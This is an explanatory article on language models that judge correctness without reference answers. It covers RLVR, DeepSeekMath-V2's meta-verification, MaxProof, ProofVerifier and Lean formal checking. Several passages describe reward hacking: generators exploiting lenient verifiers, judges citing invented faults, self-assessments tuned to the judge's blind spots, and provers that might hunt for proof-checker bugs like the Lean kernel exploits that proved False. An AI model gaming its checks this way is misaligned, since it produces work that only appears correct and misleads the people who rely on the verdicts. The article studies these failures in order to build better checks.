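# Universal verifiers: language models that judge correctness without reference answers

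## What a universal verifier is

A universal verifier is a language model meant to judge other models' outputs in many fields by general rules, without a stored correct answer for each task. The rules may be those of valid proof, the terms of a contract, or a written list of what a good answer contains. Most of the interest in such models comes from training, where developers improve a language model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. This requires a way to judge a very large number of attempts cheaply. A short program can check arithmetic, but nobody has a program that can check a ten-page proof or a piece of legal advice, and human experts are slow and expensive.

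### Training against an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward function gives each one a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more probable, and the process repeats with a new prompt. The scores are the only feedback, so if the reward function doesn't detect some kind of mistake, training won't remove that mistake and may well encourage it.

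Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the version in which an automatic check supplies the number. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, describe the form that followed DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. A program extracts the final answer $y$ and compares it with a reference answer $y^\star$, a known correct answer stored with the question. The reward is

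$$R(y, y^\star) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^\star],$$

which equals 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Equivalence allows for different ways of writing the same thing: if the stored answer is 8/5, then 1.6 should earn the reward too.

If a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can grade the response by comparing its final answer with the stored answer, 5050. This doesn't work when the prompt asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because sound and unsound proofs can end with the same sentence. A stored proof doesn't help much either, since a valid proof by another route may share hardly a line with it. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reproduced a thread in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, drew this contrast between two competitions. Answers in the AIME, an American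 school contest, are integers from 0 to 999, while proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad run to pages and take experts hours to grade.

### What a check can rest on

The word "verifier" refers to different things in this literature. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses it for an exact string match, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, a set of tests that generated code must pass, and a language model that reads the question, the true answer and the predicted answer and replies yes or no. The last is a model judge, the usual term for a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict or score, but here it only decides whether two answers agree. All four checks require someone to have prepared the answer or the tests beforehand.

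So the basis for a check matters more than whether a model does the checking. When the check compares an output with a stored reference answer, the reward is a function of the two, $R(y, y^\star)$. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the case where no adequate stored answer exists and the reward has to come from the prompt and the response alone. This is reference-free judging. For the proof about primes, a model judge would read the argument line by line and look for a step that does not follow. For an essay or a medical consultation, it might use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted.

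A formal checker is a program, such as the kernel of the proof system Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It needs no stored answer, but a person or model must first write the proof in a formal language, and most of what people ask of language models can't be expressed in one.

### Broader rewards that keep the answer key

Several methods aim to extend RLVR beyond mathematics and code. Most of them replace the matching program but still use a reference answer, so they are not universal verifiers.

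Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, start from the observation that exact matching breaks down on free-form answers in fields such as medicine, law and economics. They put a language model in its place. This "generative verifier" receives the question $x$, an expert's reference answer $a$, and the last line of the response, $y_T$, which holds the conclusion. It then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reward can be that verdict, or a softer quantity built from the probabilities $\pi$ that the verifier assigns to the two possible outputs:

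$$r = \frac{\pi(1 \mid x, a, y_T)}{\pi(0 \mid x, a, y_T) + \pi(1 \mid x, a, y_T)}.$$

A verifier that rates a response as only slightly more likely to be correct than not gives a reward of about 0.6, where a yes-or-no verdict would give 1. To get a verifier that takes less compute to run, Su and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model label 160,000 responses as matching or not matching their references, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labels.

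On college-level exam questions from 48 subjects, a 7-billion-parameter generator reached 24.2% accuracy after training on exact-match rewards and 31.2% after training on the soft rewards. The 72-billion-parameter model that taught the small verifier also graded the exam answers, so part of the gain could reflect a better fit to how that model grades. However, Su and colleagues compared its grades with human annotations on 500 examples and found strong agreement. With a different training algorithm, the soft rewards beat exact matching by 3.7 points on the exam questions, but by only 2.3 points on outside benchmarks of general reasoning and 1.0 point on outside benchmarks of mathematics.

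The verifier does not process the reasoning, so a response that reaches the expert's answer through faulty reasoning gets the same score as one that reaches it through sound reasoning.

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, goes further and removes the verifier altogether. Suppose exactly one string counts as correct. After the model has written a reasoning trace $z$, its chance of going on to write that string is $\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Since a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward for the trace is

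$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star]\big] = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z).$$

VeriFree replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer and uses the probability the model assigns to it as the reward, so the model's answer doesn't need to be generated or checked. If a reasoning trace gives the model a 30% chance of answering correctly, ordinary RLVR gives a reward of 1 on about three attempts in ten and 0 on the others. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 every time, which keeps the same average with less noise.

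The equality fails when an answer can be written correctly in several ways. A trace that leads naturally to "1.6" gets too little reward if the stored string is "8/5". Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the method worked in that setting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, their largest model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with a model-based verifier, while their smallest scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. *RLPR* (2025) drops the length limit but still rewards the probability of the reference answer. Neither approach transfers easily to proofs, because the probability of one particular ten-page proof is tiny and carries little information about whether some other proof is valid.

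Reference answers can also be used earlier, to train the verifier. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model learns to judge solutions from the question and the candidate solution alone, but its training labels record whether each candidate matched a stored answer. *V-STaR* (2024) traces this practice to Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 trained a verifier on solutions labelled right or wrong and used it to pick the best of many attempts. Once trained, such a verifier needs no answer key. To work as a universal verifier, though, it must apply what it learned on questions with keys to questions without them, and whether it does so well has to be tested.

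### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

The name comes from *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, an August 2025 report by the technology news site The Information. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was relying more and more on reinforcement learning, especially on a "universal verifier" that rated responses automatically, "even for subjective tasks like creative writing". The company had also used the verifier for the experimental model that had just solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to the same summary, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek suggested that the reinforcement learning system could become the basis of artificial general intelligence.

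OpenAI's own researchers had made compatible but much vaguer statements. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that Tworek credited one reinforcement learning system with the Olympiad result, a near-win in a programming contest and the company's new general-purpose agent. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei of the Olympiad team said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks was the early sign that had excited them. Brown added that the team would probably not go into much detail about the exact techniques. OpenAI does not appear to have published a description of the verifier since then, so its inputs, training data and error rates remain unknown.

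The medal is also only indirect evidence that the verifier was good. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each final proof and had to agree unanimously, so their verdict is direct evidence about the generator (the model whose outputs are judged), not about whatever graded it in training. Half a year later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and wrote that correctness was still hard to establish without review by human experts.

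Some people were disappointed by the report at first, because the universal verifier seemed to be a language model acting as a judge, perhaps with more computing power and better access to sources than the model it graded. Others guessed that it was more elaborate. In *proverestimator's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the user proverestimator wondered whether it involved a form of debate between models, and saw a similarity to OpenAI's earlier work on prover–verifier games. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) found that training strong models to write solutions that weak models could easily check also made the solutions easier for humans to evaluate.

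In *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, Akkus doubted that a universal verifier explained the Olympiad result and suggested calibration instead, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The published solutions contain remarks such as "Good" and "Seems hard", and on the sixth problem the model gave no answer where older models would have made one up. Akkus took this as a sign that the model had come to verify its work as part of its own reasoning, without a separate verifier.

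I don't think the argument supports that conclusion, since a judge that graded the model only during training would leave no trace in its answers.

The training that Akkus proposes as the real explanation also rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones, so using it on written proofs still requires some way to judge whether a proof is correct.

A universal verifier may well be only a language model acting as a judge, but a simple judge that is right often enough would be just as useful as an ingenious one. Openly published systems of the same general kind now exist. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, for example, uses a language model's probabilities to compute fine-grained scores, repeats the evaluation, and splits it into separate criteria. Each of these steps improves accuracy.

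### Two kinds of error

A judge can err by accepting wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, which equals one minus the true negative rate. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects, which equals one minus the true positive rate.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and seem strict even when many of the proofs it approves are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempted proofs of hard theorems are right. A judge with a 5% false rejection rate approves 95 of them. If its false acceptance rate is 10%, it also approves 90 of the 900 wrong proofs. Nearly half of its approved proofs are then wrong, although it judged more than 90% of all attempts correctly. This share grows on harder problems because fewer of the attempts are right.

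*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates false acceptance in a toy experiment. A language model has to replace each digit in a string according to a fixed rule and join the results. The verifier checks only the last pair in the final answer. Its false rejection rate is zero because every correct answer passes, but it also accepts any wrong answer whose last pair is right. A generator can therefore raise its reward without becoming more accurate, which is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting faults in the check to earn a high reward. The experimenters could distinguish higher reward from higher accuracy because they had separate labels for true correctness, which nobody has at scale for real proofs.

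### Why checking might be easier than solving

A model may be able to judge work it cannot reliably produce if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. The margin between the two abilities is called the generation–verification gap. One way to measure it is to sample many answers from a model, keep those that pass the model's own check, and see how much more accurate they are than the full sample. If they are no more accurate, the check does not help select correct answers.

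*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the hope that a model can judge answers it could rarely produce. It considers judges whose scores come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to responses. Such a judge counts as a verifier if it scores every correct response above every incorrect one by a fixed margin. A model can meet this standard while its probability of producing a correct response grows by no more than a constant factor, so a model that almost never finds a solution can learn to recognise solutions and still almost never find one. The accompanying experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are hard to find and easy to check. The result shows that a model can learn to verify solutions without learning to produce them, but not that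 this happens for, say, a long argument in algebraic geometry.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei bases a general claim on the same asymmetry. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a minute to propose but years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results correlate closely with solution quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

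The main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei notes that tests lacking the first four properties struggle to become popular, so benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks that are hard to check. The essay's more useful point may be that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and a good set of tests does it for a program. A universal verifier would do it for whole fields at once, provided that its verdicts track quality closely enough. Almost by construction, it could check work quickly and at scale, but it could not create agreement where people disagree about what counts as good.

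One approach to building such a judge is to train a language model to grade ordinary written proofs well enough that its grades can be used to train another model, as DeepSeek set out to do with DeepSeekMath-V2. Advocates of formal checking object that this kind of judge can make mistakes, and argue that models should instead write proofs in a language such as Lean, where a small program can check every step. A third approach deals with work that has no proof, such as medical advice or essays, and judges each response against a rubric that spells out what a good one must contain.

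## The case for judging proofs with a trained model

People can find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution, as referees for mathematical journals routinely do when a theorem has not been proved before. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that, since people can do this, a language model can learn to do it too. They add that a proof is more likely to be valid when a long search for faults has found none, and that the effort needed to find a real fault is a rough measure of the proof's quality.

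Most of the argument depends on the claim about long searches, which holds up to the extent that judges have some chance of noticing most real errors. Suppose a judge notices a certain subtle error in one reading out of ten. If 50 readings are independent, the chance that all of them miss the error is $0.9^{50}$, or about one in 200, so repetition can make a weak judge strong. But if the judge has no chance of noticing the error, 50 readings are no better than one.

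Shao and colleagues did not think ordinary reasoning models could judge proofs well enough. Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws, so training had no gap between generation and verification to exploit. DeepSeek planned to create that gap by training the judge first.

### Earlier judges

Trained judges of mathematics predate this argument. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers that gave each solution a numerical score without explaining it. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang and colleagues instead trained a language model to answer whether a solution is correct, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score. This judge can write out its reasoning before it decides, and users can sample several critiques and average the results. Both projects used problems with final answers, so an answer key could supply the training labels.

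A judge may not need special training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), by Huang and Yang, describes a system built from publicly available models. Its judge is prompted to pass a solution only if every step is rigorously justified, and to flag solutions that reach the right answer by an educated guess. By repeatedly checking and revising its solutions, the system reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

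OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the same problems with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI did not enter the competition but ran the problems itself under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's official score and, according to The Independent, told reporters that the graders found most of the proofs easy to follow.

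Shao and colleagues treat Google's result as showing that language models can verify complex proofs. But like OpenAI's medal, it is only indirect evidence about the judge. DeepSeek's own paper is more informative because it describes how the judge works.

### How DeepSeek trained its judge

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model then wrote candidate proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the results on a scale with three values:

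- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof in which every step is clearly justified
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

Under the instructions, a proof also can't score 1 if it relies on a result from the literature without proving it. This makes sense for school competitions, but research papers routinely cite earlier theorems without proving them, so most papers would fail. The judge learned the rules of a particular kind of exam, and a judge for research mathematics would need somewhat different ones.

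The judge receives a problem, a proof and the grading instructions, with no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults, and it ends with a score $s'$. If the expert's score was $s$, the judge earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

An exact match gets 1, and a score half a point off gets 0.5. The reward is this value multiplied by $R_{\text{format}}$, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

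### Meta-verification

This reward does not depend on whether the faults a judge reports are real. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. A judge could miss that error, claim that the proof omits a case it covers, and still receive the full reward for scoring the proof 0.5. Its analysis would then mislead anyone who used it to repair the proof.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the judge's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then put its score into the judge's reward as a further factor:

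$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the factors multiply, a correct score supported by an invented fault earns nothing when the meta-verifier gives the analysis a zero.

On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Training had rewarded the judge for satisfying the meta-verifier, so independent experts might have found a smaller improvement. The accuracy of the judge's scores stayed the same, so meta-verification seems to have improved only the analyses. That is still useful, because the rest of DeepSeek's method depends heavily on them.

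### Rewarding the generator for assessing itself

The simplest way to train a generator with a trained judge is to use the judge's score for each proof as the reward. Shao and colleagues also wanted the generator to check its own work. It could use criticism from outside, but when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

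They therefore had the generator write a proof $Y$ followed by a self-analysis $Z$, in the same format as the judge's analyses and with a score $s'$ at the end. If the judge gives the proof a score of $s$, the generator's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

A proof that the judge scores at 0.5 contributes 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 to the total, whatever the generator writes about it. If the generator also scores its proof at 0.5 and the meta-verifier gives its analysis full marks, $R_Z$ is 1 and the total is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the generator claims a perfect score and its analysis gets zero, the total stays at 0.38. Even if that analysis got full marks, the total would be only 0.50, because the self-assigned score is half a point off.

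The same arithmetic for all three scores gives these rewards:

| Judge's score for the proof | Accurate self-score, sound analysis | Self-score of 1, analysis scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

A sound and accurate self-assessment adds 0.24 in every row, while raising the proof's score by half a point adds 0.38. So the generator can't do best by submitting weak proofs with honest self-assessments. A flawless proof with a worthless self-assessment scores 0.76, more than a half-right proof with a perfect one. The generator gets the highest reward by looking for faults in a draft, fixing as many as possible and reporting the rest. DeepSeek explains this in its prompt and includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know".

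However, the reward measures agreement with the judge, even when the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1. A generator that reports the flaw and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while a generator that reports no flaws can earn 1. Training therefore encourages the generator to report only the flaws that the judge can find.

### Labels without human graders

As the generator improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, and the judge needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Human labelling slows down for the same reason. Shao and colleagues first helped their experts by giving them several of the judge's analyses as leads. Reviewing those leads amounted to meta-verification, which is easier than finding faults from scratch, so they handed that work to a model too. The automatic procedure goes as follows:

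1. The judge writes a number of independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier produces several assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault holds up in any analysis, the label is 1. In all other cases the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

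In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure.

Repeated reading would not work here without meta-verification. If a judge invents a fault in one in twenty readings of a sound proof, 50 independent readings will produce at least one false alarm about 92% of the time. The meta-verifier removes these false alarms. But it examines only reported faults, so it can't catch an error that every analysis misses. A proof with such an error gets a label of 1 and goes into the next round's training data, where it teaches the new judge to make the same mistake. The only safeguard is the number and variety of the readings, which may still share blind spots.

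### DeepSeekMath-V2's results

The finished model writes and judges proofs. On contest problems, it kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, checked them many times and revised the best ones. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points (83.3%). On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), it solved four problems and got partial credit on another, scoring 73.8%. Shao and colleagues count both results as gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in North America, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and made minor errors on the other. It scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

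Mathematical experts graded these proofs, but the paper does not name the experts or mention any official grading. All three contests also took place before the model appeared. These are reasons for some caution about the exact scores, though grading would have to be very lenient to make a mediocre prover seem to solve nearly all of the Putnam.

Other comparisons in the paper are weaker evidence because DeepSeekMath-V2's own judge did the grading. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics. In an experiment on problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, it made 32 separate attempts at each problem and picked the proof it rated highest. The chosen proofs scored much better than the average attempt. This shows that the generator had learned to predict the judge's scores, which it was rewarded for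 doing, but it is evidence of better proofs only to the extent that the judge was right.

The paper also does not test how strong the generator would have been without the self-assessment reward. A later project suggests that this reward may not be essential. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe an olympiad system from the chip company NVIDIA. They trained one of its three models with DeepSeek's reward but changed the weights on the proof and the self-assessment from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0, so only the proof counted. The system still won a gold medal at IMO 2026. But another of the three models had learned from examples that included self-evaluations and meta-verification, so the result doesn't show that a system can do without these skills altogether.

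### MaxProof and the preference for strict judges

The Chinese company MiniMax accepted the general argument for a model judge, but it used outside frontier models as judges while it trained its M3 model to write proofs. In a blog post about the project, MiniMax explains that its earlier models were not good enough at verification to follow DeepSeek's method. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that M3 scored 35 of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, above the human gold-medal threshold on both.

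MiniMax's main principle is that a judge used for training should have a low false acceptance rate, even if it then rejects more correct proofs. An earlier MiniMax model had learned to exploit a single, more lenient judge. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempted proofs, the judge approved 95 right proofs and 90 wrong ones. A stricter judge that accepts only 1% of the wrong proofs but rejects 30% of the right ones would approve 70 right proofs and 9 wrong ones. The generator can make up for the lost right proofs with more attempts, but each wrong proof that is rewarded makes it more likely to produce similar ones.

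MaxProof's training judge evaluates proofs in three stages. First, simple rules give zero to malformed or excessively long outputs. A language model then rewrites the remaining proofs in a uniform format, so that style has less influence on the score. Finally, three differently configured judges score each proof between 0 and 1, and the lowest score becomes the reward.

The judges run on two different models, which makes it harder for the generator to adapt to the biases of one. Some judges receive a grading scheme for the problem, while others have to find errors without one. The grading schemes draw on human solutions, usually from forum comments, so this part of the reward still depends on reference answers. MaxProof is therefore weaker evidence than DeepSeekMath-V2 for purely reference-free judging.

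MiniMax also trained M3 to judge proofs itself. The model has to list a proof's errors and then choose one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". Its reward is

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{error}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}},$$

where $R_{\text{error}}$ measures how well the listed errors match those that the strictest of the outside judges had found. This deals with the same loophole as DeepSeek's meta-verification, since a correct verdict with invented reasons earns at most 0.3. The drawback is that M3 gets no credit for a real error that the outside judges missed, so it is likely to inherit their blind spots.

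A capable model that reads an incomplete proof may fill in the missing step itself and then approve the proof. MiniMax also prompted the judge to separate what is written in the proof from what the judge has inferred, and counts this among the changes that helped most. The company does not say in its post who graded the two olympiad results.

### ProofVerifier's training data

DeepSeek's method needs experts to label the first proofs, and MiniMax's needs several frontier models to grade every attempt. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper source of training data. The main shortage is of wrong proofs, because published solutions are almost always right. A judge trained only on right proofs would not learn to reject anything.

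The researchers, most of them at Peking University, had four language models produce proofs for competition problems by writing them from scratch, rephrasing published ones, or filling in key steps that the researchers had removed. The errors from filling in steps were the hardest to notice because the rest of the proof still read like a careful human solution.

To label a proof, the researchers collected five verdicts from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They then divided the proofs into slices, each with one combination of problem source, writing method and model, and had people check a small sample from each slice over three rounds. They threw out a slice if the people and the models agreed on less than 75% of the sample in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. They accepted 18 of 30 slices, with average agreement of 94.3%. The accepted slices,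 together with published solutions, some student work and some deliberately empty proofs, gave 20,904 training examples. The checking took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained judges on 238 proofs with human labels, including proofs on which the labelling models had disagreed. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 72.5% accuracy to 82.4%. Two of the three models that had supplied its training labels, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 74.5% on the same test. The judge probably did better than these models because five unanimous verdicts are more reliable than one verdict from any of them. This gives some support to the view that judges can improve without a matching increase in expert labour. However, requiring unanimity removes the proofs on which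 models disagree, and a judge could probably learn most from those.

Variety in the training data mattered a great deal. When Yang and colleagues used only one way of writing proofs, their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 69.9% instead of 76.8%, below the 71.6% that the same model scored before any training. Results from another judge of the same size, trained on about 3,000 proofs labelled entirely by people, also suggest that variety matters. That judge scored 82.0% on a test set from the same collection as its training data but only 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test, where their own judge scored 76.8%. The score on unfamiliar proofs matters most for a universal judge, and *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* likewise warns that results on a single benchmark can be misleading.

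ProofVerifier's reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right, so it can again be rewarded for rejecting a flawed proof on the basis of invented faults. Yang and colleagues added a second model that withholds the reward when an analysis is repetitive, garbled or abrupt. This model does not check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis that gives false reasons for a correct verdict still receives the full reward.

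### The Olympiad in 2026

AI systems made news with gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2025, and a year later the best systems had perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at IMO 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), which also relays RedNote's statement that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for grading. In an informal test by the investor Deedy Das, four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored 42. These reports do not describe how the companies trained their models, so we can't tell from them how much a trained judge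 contributed to the scores.

NVIDIA's system scored lower but is far better documented. It worked entirely in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6.

The system's own judges gave a total of about 32. Moshkov and colleagues later got roughly the same total from a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The whole difference from the official score came from problems 3 and 6, where the model judges gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. The error is small, but models from four companies made it in the same direction, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a "shared blind spot". Having the same judges grade the proofs more times would probably not have corrected it.

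The judges were still useful on one of these problems, problem 6. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline, and it found a new proof that the judges rated above the submitted one. Independent mathematicians, grading unofficially, gave the new proof four points out of seven.

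## The case for checking proofs in Lean

Judges built on models from four companies overrated NVIDIA's proofs on the same two Olympiad problems. Advocates of formal checking see such mistakes as a permanent risk of judging proofs by reading them, because a well-written proof can convince a reader even if it has a gap. A formal checker applies the same rules no matter how persuasive the proof is or how capable its author, so its verdicts don't become less reliable as provers grow stronger.

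Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that checking ordinary written reasoning requires either known solutions or systems that nobody can fully trust, while a formal check works just as well on an unsolved problem. They give this as a reason for building AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system.

Mathematicians have had suitable rules for about a century. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, where each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written strictly this way. Mathematicians write in prose and leave out small steps, and nobody can personally check every result they rely on.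 The Simons Foundation, in *From Trust to Verification* (2026), calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean as a way to remove it.

### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Like many programming languages, it gives every value a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and rejects a program that supplies text where a number belongs. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof is a term (a piece of code) that has this type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type.

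Hubert and colleagues give a very short example, which says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. As a complete Lean theorem it could look like this:

```lean
theorem swap_order : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The part before `:=` states that for all propositions P and Q, "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The second line is the proof, a function that takes two propositions and a proof of "P and Q". That proof is a pair of `hp`, a proof of P, and `hq`, a proof of Q. The function returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. Lean confirms that `hq` has type Q and `hp` has type P, so the new pair has the required type, "Q and P". If the function returned `⟨hp, hq⟩` instead, Lean would reject the theorem because the pair would have a proof of P where a proof of Q is needed.

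People rarely write longer proofs this way. They use tactics, which are commands that build the term for them, such as "simplify this expression" or "split this goal into cases". Neither a complicated tactic nor a language model that chooses it has to be trustworthy, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished term. Users do have to trust the kernel, so its size matters. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean's designers kept it simple partly because people repeatedly found logical flaws in the more complex kernel of Coq, an older proof assistant. Nobody reported such a flaw in Lean 3's kernel during that version's history.

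Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. In June 2026, Lean's developers (2026) counted more than 270,000 formalized theorems by over 750 contributors. An author can cite any of these theorems without proving it again.

Lean code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so authors can sketch an argument and fill in the gaps later. An author can also declare a new axiom, even one that states the theorem itself. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows any use of `sorry`. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use this command to tell a full proof from a conditional one. Proofs built on Mathlib normally depend on at most three standard axioms, so anything else on the list is a warning sign.

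### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program too, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in it. Both let malicious code get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, that bug could be exploited only by malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had more direct ways to cheat.

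The second bug, a mistake in how the kernel handled a certain kind of definition, was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the bug and contained no `sorry`. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. According to de Moura's account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a small proof of False three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

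According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the bug also got past comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

A proof checker can't be persuaded, but a bug could still make it accept an invalid proof. A prover rewarded for passing the check might learn to search for such bugs, and strong models are evidently good at finding them. A second checker makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Still, a bug is much easier to fix than a model judge's blind spot. When several language models overrate the same argument, there is usually no line of code to fix, whereas a checker's developers could find and correct the faulty code and let everyone recheck old proofs with the new version.

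### AlphaProof: Lean as the reward

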